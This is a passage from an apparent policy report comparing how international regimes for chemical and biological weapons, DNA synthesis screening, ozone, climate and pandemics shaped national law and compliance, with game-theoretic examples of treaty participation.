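The OPCW also relies on states' own reports. Only nine of the 27 states without a reported law answered its 2025 questionnaire. Some other states reported less legislation than in earlier years, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping. The OPCW still reviews draft bills, pairs experienced national authorities with newer ones and invites politicians to visit. In the year to July 2025, its programme for influential visitors hosted four decision-makers, all from one country.

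According to a statement on the OPCW website (2025), the parties should go beyond the full set of initial measures and also control transfers, regulate chemical safety and security, and oversee research that could serve both peaceful and military ends.

### The biological convention's missing inspectorate

In 2019 the OPCW had around 500 staff and an annual budget of about €70 million, according to Rhodes and Kemp, while the BWC had a support unit of three people. The parties agreed to add a fourth post in 2022. The unit prepares meetings and collects governments' reports on laboratories and outbreaks, but it has no power to carry out inspections. Governments have promised to send each other these reports, but many never do.

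In the 1990s, governments negotiated a protocol to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. It would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and an organisation like the OPCW. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and would expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets. The negotiations ended that year without a protocol.

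The parties did not seriously return to verification until their 2022 review conference, which set up a working group on seven topics, including verification and national implementation. The group's mandate, as read into the record at its February 2026 session, includes "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations (2026)). Every decision needs consensus. The August 2025 session adopted only a procedural report (CBW Events, *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025)).

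By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of a final report's text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That percentage overstates how close the talks are to success, because no paragraph binds any government until all governments accept the whole report, and the chair had set aside several of the hardest subjects, including economic sanctions and the role of consensus.

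CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States also caused difficulties by questioning the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification and by speaking, alone, against letting donors other than the parties pay into a trust fund for cooperation. Delegates also had to work out whether a 2011 request for information "biannually" meant twice a year or every two years.

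Governments also disagree about trade. Some want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful work, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, explains in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

The group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" if that session fails. Even a successful session would not produce inspectors, because the draft leaves verification for further discussion. It would create one body for scientific advice and another for international cooperation.

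A few individual delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better, and CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol. The protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons, so it might suit investigations of alleged attacks, but it would not help with countries that have never outlawed making them.

### Why only one treaty got inspectors

The simplest explanation is that chemical weapons are easier to monitor. Building a chemical arsenal takes large plants and bulk ingredients. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the CWC, and inspectors watched the destruction of these stocks, which was completed in 2023. A biological programme can be much smaller and can use the same equipment as a vaccine maker, so an inspection may not show whether a site is being used to make weapons.

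Chemical manufacturers helped to design the CWC's inspections and tested them at their own plants. They wanted to distance themselves from weapons, and the treaty would restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. The American chemical industry therefore lobbied the Senate to ratify it. American drug and biotechnology companies faced no similar threat to their exports, and they objected to routine visits under the BWC protocol because they feared losing trade secrets.

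The CWC also came at a better time for agreeing on inspections. In 1972 the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors on its territory, and the United States had already given up its biological weapons, which it considered of limited military use. By the time governments completed the CWC, the Cold War was over and the two powers had been inspecting each other's missile sites for years.

Together these reasons explain the lack of inspectors fairly well, but they do not explain why the BWC has so few people to help with legislation. A lawyer can check whether a country has criminalized biological weapons by reading its laws, however hard the weapons are to find. Yet the 2016 review of Resolution 1540 found that fewer states had outlawed making biological weapons than making chemical ones. A legal office like the OPCW's might narrow that gap, at a small fraction of the cost of an inspectorate.

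### The Soviet programme and Syria

The Soviet Union, one of the BWC's three depositaries, committed the worst known breach of the convention. After signing, it greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States challenged that account, but the convention gave nobody the power to inspect the site, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council.

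A scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the scale of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Russia, the United States and Britain then agreed to visit each other's facilities. The visits stopped within a few years and never reached Russia's main military laboratories, and Russia suffered no formal penalty.

CBW Events credits the Biological Weapons Convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. That may be right, but the weapons' military drawbacks would also have discouraged governments from acquiring them.

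Syria is the best test of the CWC's stronger machinery. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. Inspectors supervised the destruction of the stocks Syria declared, but government forces went on using chemical weapons. In 2017 Russia blocked the renewal of a joint UN-OPCW investigation, so in 2018 the CWC's parties set up their own team to identify attackers. In April 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once around the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017.

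The OPCW's Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare what it had hidden. Abdulghany, who heads a Syrian human rights organisation that documents the attacks, writes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria took none of the required steps. In April 2021, four years after those attacks, the parties voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights and bar it from office, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. No member had faced this sanction before, according to Newsday (2026). Syria remained a party and could still attend meetings.

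The suspension did not change the government's behaviour, and Syria cooperated only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new authorities opened sites and archives, and in June 2026 they added previously hidden facilities, munitions and materials to Syria's declaration. The Executive Council restored the country's rights on 9 July 2026, although 19 of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised were still unresolved.

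The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every step before regaining its rights, so the parties had to make an exception. This was sensible because the new government was cooperating and the old one had hidden the weapons. But the exception may encourage a future offender to bargain for its rights before it has disclosed everything.

The CWC's inspectors did establish the kind of facts that the Soviet Union had been able to deny for thirteen years. They showed that Syria's declaration was false and kept evidence that prosecutors may still use. But finding a violation is much easier than stopping one, particularly when a permanent member of the Security Council protects the offender. Ukraine has asked the OPCW for help with alleged attacks on its territory and in June 2025 received a report on a third visit by the organisation's experts (CBW Magazine (2025)). On such visits, the experts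 collect and test samples but do not identify who carried out an attack.

### Who may buy synthetic DNA

A law against biological weapons does not settle whether a company may sell genetic material from a dangerous virus to a stranger. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires governments to "prevent" the making of these weapons, which suggests that they should control such sales, but it does not mention suppliers.

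Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from commercial companies. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. If something looks wrong, staff investigate before deciding whether to make the DNA. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private companies in the United States took the first steps toward screening after scientists built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and voluntary screening software followed in the mid-2000s.

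Gammack, who runs a synthesis company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, while a competitor that skips it may win the sale. Companies that screen therefore lose business to those that don't, and a dangerous customer may need only one such supplier.

The United States made nucleic acid synthesis screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the screening framework (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). They issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

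Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A recipient that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

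These penalties are strong for people who depend on federal grants, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with only private customers does not have to screen. A later president can also rewrite the policy without a vote in Congress.

Experts cited in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, welcomed the policy but raised further problems. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford University said that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

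Two bills in Congress would go further. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen their orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A House bill followed on 31 August and went to committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026)). Both bills will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends in January 2027.

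Support for a law is unusually broad. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for compulsory screening, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). California legislators have considered a state bill, but Gammack warns that customers could easily get around separate state rules.

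Rules elsewhere are also incomplete. The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties for suppliers in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also mentions an initiative in New Zealand. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so strict American rules could lead some customers to buy abroad.

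Hopkins thinks American rules might spread without a treaty, because foreign companies that want to sell in the United States would have to meet them. This could work for large exporters, but a small supplier that sells only in its own country would have no reason to change.

The DNA industry today resembles the chemical industry of the early 1990s more than the drug companies that opposed inspections in 2001. Suppliers already keep records of their orders, and many of the largest want their competitors to face the same rules. An international agreement on screening would therefore have a better chance than a general inspection system for biology. Unlike the BWC's ban, screening relies on lists of known dangers, so the agreement would need regular updates. NTI wants Congress to have officials review the American rules every two years, which is a reasonable pace for a national agency but very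 fast for a treaty.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. Mirror life would be an organism built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and scientists expect doing so would take at least another decade.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with few natural enemies. Some of these scientists had previously worked towards making mirror cells. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence shows them to be safe, and that funders not pay for such work. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium in 2025, but neither recommendation is binding.

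The BWC would prohibit a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, but it would not stop a university from making one out of curiosity or for medical research. No country appears to have passed a law specifically against mirror life. General laboratory law may cover part of the problem. The European Union, for example, regulates microorganisms whose genetic material has been altered in ways that do not occur naturally, but lawyers could dispute whether this includes a cell assembled from scratch. Even where such a law applies, it usually governs how to contain an organism rather than whether to create it.

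The main disagreement is over how much a ban should cover. Individual mirror-image molecules cannot reproduce, and some may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A broad ban could stop useful work on these molecules, while a ban only on finished organisms might apply too late to control the steps that make one possible.

States would give up little by agreeing today to a narrow ban on creating mirror organisms, since no company sells them and no laboratory would have to close. In the earlier example where safety depended on all twenty states, complying with a rule at a loss of 2 was worthwhile for a state only if each of the others was at least about 92% likely to comply. At a loss of 0.1, that threshold falls to about 79%. States would have more to give up once companies had invested in the technology, so governments have a good reason to agree on a ban before then.

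## The ozone and climate agreements

Companies had been selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for more than fifty years when governments agreed to limit them. These chemicals, used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the stratospheric ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments addressed ozone depletion, and later climate change, by starting each time with a framework convention that promised cooperation but set no binding limits. The ozone convention led to a protocol that phased out nearly all the chemicals. The climate convention led to a protocol that the United States never ratified, and then to an agreement under which each state sets its own target.

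### How the Montreal Protocol works

The Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly asked states to do research and share information. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 and required its parties to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country cannot meet its target by closing its factories and buying abroad. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten more years to comply.

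The parties can tighten these schedules through an adjustment, which binds every party six months after formal notice without each having to ratify it. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries to 1996. Since 1990, passing an adjustment by vote has required majorities among both the richer and the poorer parties, but the parties have always reached consensus instead.

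Adding a new group of chemicals to the Montreal Protocol still requires a ratified amendment. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By September 2025, 164 parties had ratified it, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO).

The protocol also restricts trade with countries that have not joined it. From 1990 its parties could not import CFCs from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. The import ban later extended to products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party could avoid these bans by proving that it met the protocol's limits.

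India and China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first, arguing that richer countries had caused the damage and should pay for the substitutes. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of compliance in developing countries, and India and China both joined the protocol within two years. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the fund's projects, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes.

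The protocol's Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the previous three-year budget was $965 million and that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that countries would need at least $1.23 billion.

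### From a national limit to a company's licence

A government that has promised to limit its consumption must control what companies make and import. A 1997 amendment therefore requires parties to license imports and exports of the chemicals. The government can divide its national limit into quotas, issue a licence for each shipment and have customs officers turn away unlicensed shipments.

The United States had already written limits into the Clean Air Act in 1990. The Environmental Protection Agency gave each producer and importer allowances, which they used up with every kilogram they made or imported, and it reduced the allowances each year. Congress set 2000 as the end date for CFCs but told the agency to move faster if the parties to the protocol did. When the parties chose 1996, the agency could change its regulations without a new vote in Congress.

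This is a good answer to the worry that treaties and statutes cannot keep up with technology, though American courts do not treat everything the parties decide as law. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that the parties' decisions on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were political commitments that it could not enforce.

Licensing does not stop companies from cheating. In the mid-1990s, smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs into the United States, much of it through Miami. A more serious breach came to light in 2018, when scientists found that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Using data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers had apparently kept using the chemical illegally. Chinese authorities raided factories,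 and global emissions fell sharply by 2019.

China had the necessary law but did not enforce it well enough, and the evidence came from air measurements rather than from China's reports. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant, also still exceed what governments report. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at their November 2026 meeting, the parties encouraged voluntary data sharing but failed to agree on new monitoring stations or on improvements to licensing.

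A party that misses a target usually gets help before it faces penalties. Russia admitted in the 1990s that it would miss the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs. The other parties restricted where it could export them, donors paid to close its plants, and production ended in 2000.

### Recovery of the ozone layer

Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to levels before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The last full scientific assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of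 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest since 1979, but the Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to unusually strong cold winds around Antarctica. Paul Newman, who led NASA's ozone research for many years, said the hole could have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). In a simulation by Newman and colleagues (2009), a world without the protocol lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. The simulation probably overstates what the protocol prevented, because it assumed that production of these chemicals would grow by 3% a year, which governments might not have tolerated as skin cancers multiplied.

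The protocol has its own gap. It exempts chemicals that factories use as feedstocks (raw materials for other products) because its drafters assumed that very little would leak. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that feedstock emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Closing this gap means changing the scope of a rule that every country has already accepted.

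Almost all parties met their first HFC targets, and world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The amendment could avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to an estimate from the 2022 assessment repeated in the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

### When a trade ban makes joining pay

In the earlier example with twenty states, a state that adopted the rule was always 1.5 worse off than if it had stayed out. Suppose the adopting states form a treaty and refuse to trade the affected goods with outsiders, and each party's ban leaves an outsider 0.1 worse off.

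| Other states in the treaty | Net cost of joining | Trade lost by staying out | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Stay out |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No difference |
| 16 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Join |
| 19 | 1.5 | 1.9 | Join |

A state benefits from joining only if more than fifteen other states have joined. Below that tipping point, each member does better by leaving, so the treaty collapses. Above it, every state wants to join. The same rule and penalty can therefore produce a treaty with no members or one with twenty.

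A treaty can help states past the tipping point by taking effect only once enough of them have joined. If it requires seventeen members, each has sixteen partners from the start, so leaving would save it 1.5 but cost it 1.6 in trade. The remaining three states would lose even more by staying out. The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven ratifications, but they had to represent at least two-thirds of world consumption, so most of the important markets were included from the start.

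The ban may also hurt the states that impose it. If a party loses 0.05 for each outsider it refuses to trade with, joining benefits a state only when at least seventeen others have already joined. A more burdensome rule may have no tipping point. If the burden were 3 instead of 2, joining would leave a state 2.5 worse off, while a ban by all nineteen others would leave it only 1.9 worse off.

### Barrett's theory and its rival

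The economist Scott Barrett developed the theory behind this calculation in a 1994 paper and in his book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). There is no world government to make states keep their promises, so he argues that a treaty has to be self-enforcing. Members must do better by staying in than by leaving, and any threat against a state that leaves must be one the others would want to carry out.

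Without a trade ban, members cannot credibly threaten to abandon the rule if a state leaves. If all twenty states are members and one leaves, the other nineteen still gain 7.5 each by keeping the rule and nothing by dropping it, so they will keep it. The state that left knows this, and it gains 9.5 instead of the 8 it had as a member.

The threat is believable only when the treaty is so small that one departure would leave the remaining members with nothing to gain from it. With five members, each gains 0.5, but if one leaves, the other four only break even. In this model the treaty settles at about five members, who produce a world gain of 40 out of a possible 160. If the rule cost 8 instead of 2, seventeen states would join by the same reasoning, but each rule would then produce a net gain of only 2. Barrett concludes that such treaties attract many members mainly when cooperation brings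 little gain.

Trade bans avoid this problem because the remaining members can punish a country that leaves without giving up the rule themselves. Barrett thinks the threat of a ban was credible for ozone. CFC factories might otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty, so its members had reasons of their own to refuse those countries' products.

The rival explanation is that the ozone problem was easy to solve. A few large chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. It endorsed international limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes, which in many uses turned out to be cheaper than companies had feared.

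The United States, the largest producer, also had little reason to free ride. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein emphasises an official American estimate that compliance would cost the country $21 billion. The estimated benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, were about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others joined. Even if the benefits were a tenth as large, the United States would have gained by legislating without a treaty.

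This explains the early support of rich countries better than Barrett's theory does. It explains less well why countries with growing industries and less concern about skin cancer joined. South Korea is the usual example of a country that joined because of the trade ban, since it exported many of the affected products, while India and China bargained for money. The ban and the fund took effect at about the same time, and almost every country joined, so nobody can say precisely how many joined because of each.

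A treaty on another hazard could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade ban and fund, but not the cheap substitutes that were available for CFCs. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and making nearly any product causes some greenhouse gas emissions. A ban on trade with high-emitting countries would therefore hurt the countries imposing it far more than the protocol's ban on CFC trade did.

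### From Kyoto to Paris

The UN climate convention of 1992 set out general duties and a non-binding aim for rich countries to return to their 1990 emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave those countries binding targets, which averaged about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008–2012. It set no targets for China, India or other developing countries, although the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against any agreement that exempted them. President Clinton signed the protocol but never submitted it for ratification.

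Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was also weak. A state had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but it could avoid this by refusing a target for that period or leaving the protocol. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011. Japan and Russia stayed in but took no second target. The amendment containing the second round of targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

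The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped negotiated national targets. Each party must submit a new target every five years, pursue domestic measures to achieve it and report on its progress. Parties have no legal duty to achieve their targets, and the compliance committee may not punish them. These terms attracted nearly every country, including China and the United States. In Barrett's terms, Paris achieved wide participation by asking states to do little beyond what they had chosen themselves.

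Some governments now supplement the agreement with trade pressure. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, found in simulations that modest tariffs on all goods from non-members could hold together a large group of states with a common carbon price. The European Union has chosen a narrower measure. Since January 2026, it has imposed a charge on the emissions from making imported steel, cement and a few other goods. The EU deducts any carbon price already paid abroad, so a foreign government can collect the money itself by taxing its own industry's emissions. Turkey, which sells much of its industrial output to the EU, passed its first climate law in July 2025, apparently in part because of the charge. The law provides a legal basis for emissions trading.

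Large economies can use the same kind of pressure against a treaty. In October 2025 the United States threatened tariffs and other measures against countries that supported a carbon price on international shipping, and governments voted to postpone their decision for a year.

### Whether Paris changed national law

Almost every state joined the Paris Agreement within a few years, so researchers have no good comparison group. They can look at when countries passed their laws, but other things changed at the same time, including the price of solar panels.

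Iacobuta and colleagues (2018) counted climate laws, strategies and targets in nearly every country from 2007 to 2017. Laws and strategies spread quickly in the first half of the decade, probably because the 2009 Copenhagen summit was approaching, then levelled off at a coverage of 70% of world emissions. Emission targets spread rapidly before the Paris summit and covered 89% of emissions by 2017. This suggests that the Paris negotiations produced pledges more reliably than laws, although the study ends too soon to include laws that took several years to draft. Nachmany and Mangan (2018) found only 16 countries whose domestic targets were at least as ambitious as their Paris pledges.

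Germany shows how the Paris Agreement can work through a national statute. Its 2019 climate act cited the Paris temperature goals and set yearly emissions limits up to 2030. In 2021 the Constitutional Court held that the act left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030, and told parliament to specify the later cuts. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55% to a 65% cut and moved the deadline for climate neutrality forward to 2045. The court relied on the German constitution, but it treated the act's Paris goal as the standard parliament had chosen for itself. The same act would not have had this result in a country with weaker courts.

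National laws seem to reduce emissions. Eskander and Fankhauser (2020) studied 133 countries between 1999 and 2016 and found that each new climate law lowered carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 0.78% in its first three years and by 1.79% after that. Countries that pass such laws may also be those whose emissions would have fallen anyway, and the study's statistical controls can only partly correct for this.

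### Warming and withdrawals

By 9 November 2026, 163 parties had submitted new targets, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that governments failed to adopt at that month's climate conference. According to the draft, the Paris Agreement has lowered expected warming from more than 4°C, on some earlier projections, to about 2.6°C if countries carry out their plans.

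That comparison overstates the agreement's effect, because it compares some of the higher old forecasts with promises that states have yet to keep. The UN Environment Programme's latest report, as summarised in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.1°C if governments also meet their net-zero targets. Fully meeting the new targets would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, whereas the path that comes closest to 1.5°C requires a 45% cut.

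The programme does find evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, according to the summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). It also notes that wind and solar power have grown faster than even optimistic forecasts. Cheaper technology made the policies easier to adopt, but earlier policies in Germany, China and elsewhere had helped make the technology cheap, so it is hard to isolate how much the Paris Agreement contributed.

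The United States left the agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month the Trump administration also said it would leave the 1992 convention. The first departure did not cause others to follow, but the second has made the outlook worse, according to a co-author of the UN report quoted in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's.

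After the withdrawal, the gap between what countries promise and what their policies will achieve appeared to narrow, largely because analysts removed the American pledge from the total. Compliance with a treaty can therefore seem to improve when a state with an unmet promise leaves.

### The Court's 2025 climate opinion

On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave a unanimous opinion on what states must do about climate change. Law students in the Pacific started the campaign for the opinion, Vanuatu took it up, and the UN General Assembly sent the question to the Court in 2023.

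The Court said that the Paris Agreement leaves states less freedom than many governments had assumed. A state's target must be capable of making an adequate contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C. The state must use its best efforts to meet that target, including domestic measures reasonably capable of achieving it, but it does not have to guarantee success.

The Court also relied on the customary duty of due diligence, which applies to states outside the treaties too. The standard is stringent for climate change because the danger is so serious. A state may be responsible if it fails to pass the laws and regulations needed to limit a company's emissions, even though those emissions are not automatically the state's act. The Court added that licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuels may also be a breach. The American withdrawal from Paris therefore does not free the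 United States from every duty to regulate its companies.

A duty to legislate can therefore exist without a treaty that states it. The duty is to prevent significant harm to the environment, so lawyers can try to extend it to other hazards, including some uses of AI. But it does not specify how many tonnes a power plant may emit, the kind of detail that the Montreal Protocol's schedules supplied for CFCs.

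An advisory opinion is not binding. The Court did not decide whether any particular country had broken the law, and it cannot order a country to pass a statute or pay damages in an advisory opinion. A state that wanted compensation would have to bring a separate case and show a sufficiently direct and certain link between another state's conduct and its own loss. Neither China nor the United States accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so suing either would be difficult.

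National judges can still use the opinion to interpret their own law, and governments can cite it in negotiations. The aftermath of the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons suggests that such opinions may have little effect when powerful states disagree. The judges unanimously said that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the negotiations to a conclusion. In 2014 the Marshall Islands tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to do so. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and in 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases without deciding whether those states had broken the law.

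## The WHO Pandemic Agreement

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) negotiated the Pandemic Agreement in the aftermath of Covid-19 and adopted it in May 2025. Even so, it leaves governments at least as much freedom as the Paris Agreement, which lets each state set its own climate target. The Pandemic Agreement has not entered into force, and no state can sign it until governments adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. They still disagree about the annex.

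### What the Health Regulations already required

States had binding duties on outbreaks long before Covid-19. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, WHO members adopted the International Health Regulations of 2005, which took effect in 2007 and cover 196 countries, according to *Navigating Hurdles* (Sheerah, Alzaaqi and colleagues, 2024). Each state must be able to detect outbreaks, test samples and respond. It must also notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency.

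Regulations of this kind need no ratification and bind every WHO member that does not reject them by a deadline. This brought nearly every country into the system quickly, but many failed to build what it required. They had until June 2012, but by late 2014 only 64 states had told the WHO they had finished. Kandel and colleagues (2020) analysed pre-pandemic reports from 182 countries and rated 104 of those countries (57%) as ready to deal with an outbreak of a new disease.

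Even that figure may be too generous, because governments grade themselves in these reports. In *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, Deol, Hannon and colleagues (2025) note that researchers routinely question the scores, which governments can manipulate. Outside experts can carry out a Joint External Evaluation, but only of countries that volunteer.

High scores were also poor predictors of how countries would fare. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which outside researchers compile, ranked the United States and the United Kingdom as the two best-prepared countries. Both went on to have higher death rates from Covid-19 than many countries ranked far below them. Sheerah and colleagues attribute the Regulations' failure to a lack of political commitment and weak enforcement, as well as to unequal capacity. The rule had about the right scope, but states faced few consequences for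 neglecting it.

### From the 2021 decision to adoption

In March 2021, 25 heads of government and international agencies called for a pandemic treaty, and that December the WHO's 194 members agreed to negotiate one. Some rich countries that supported the idea were also stockpiling vaccines and opposing India and South Africa's proposal to waive patents on them. In 2021 vaccination coverage reached about 75% in high-income countries and 2% in low-income ones, according to *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* (Ortiz-Millán, 2024). Developing countries therefore came to the talks wanting guaranteed supplies, while richer countries mostly wanted earlier warning of outbreaks.

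The negotiators missed their deadline of May 2024. Health Policy Watch reported that a slimmer draft that September moved key decisions to the Conference of the Parties, the assembly of member states that will meet once the agreement is in force. On the planned last day of talks, in April 2025, delegates worked for more than 24 hours without agreeing on technology transfer, according to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025). They settled it a few days later. In May a committee of the World Health Assembly approved the text by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it the next day.

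### What the negotiators weakened

The WHO released the "zero draft" in February 2023 as a starting point. Comparing it with the final text shows which ideas were dropped, but exaggerates how much anyone gave up, because no government had accepted the draft.

| Subject | Zero draft, 2023 | Adopted text, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevention | Sovereignty over health policy, provided that a state's activities do not damage other countries | Sovereign right to legislate, without that condition; prevention plans, subject to available resources |
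| Pathogens and benefits | Samples and genetic sequences shared within a fixed number of hours; 20% of pandemic products for the WHO, half of it donated | A similar 20% target for "participating" manufacturers; an annex to settle most of the rest |
| Technology transfer | Support for temporary patent waivers in a pandemic | Transfer "as mutually agreed" |
| Funding | At least 5% of health spending for pandemic work | Maintain or increase funding, subject to available resources |
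| Compliance | Common indicators and a universal peer review | Periodic reports and a "non-punitive" mechanism |

Developed countries wanted an annex with more detailed duties on prevention, and most developing countries opposed it. Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, reports that the compromise was non-binding guidance, with no guarantee of extra money. The opposition was reasonable because, without funding, strict duties would have required poor countries to pay for expensive monitoring of farms and wildlife markets, while much of the benefit went to other countries, including rich ones.

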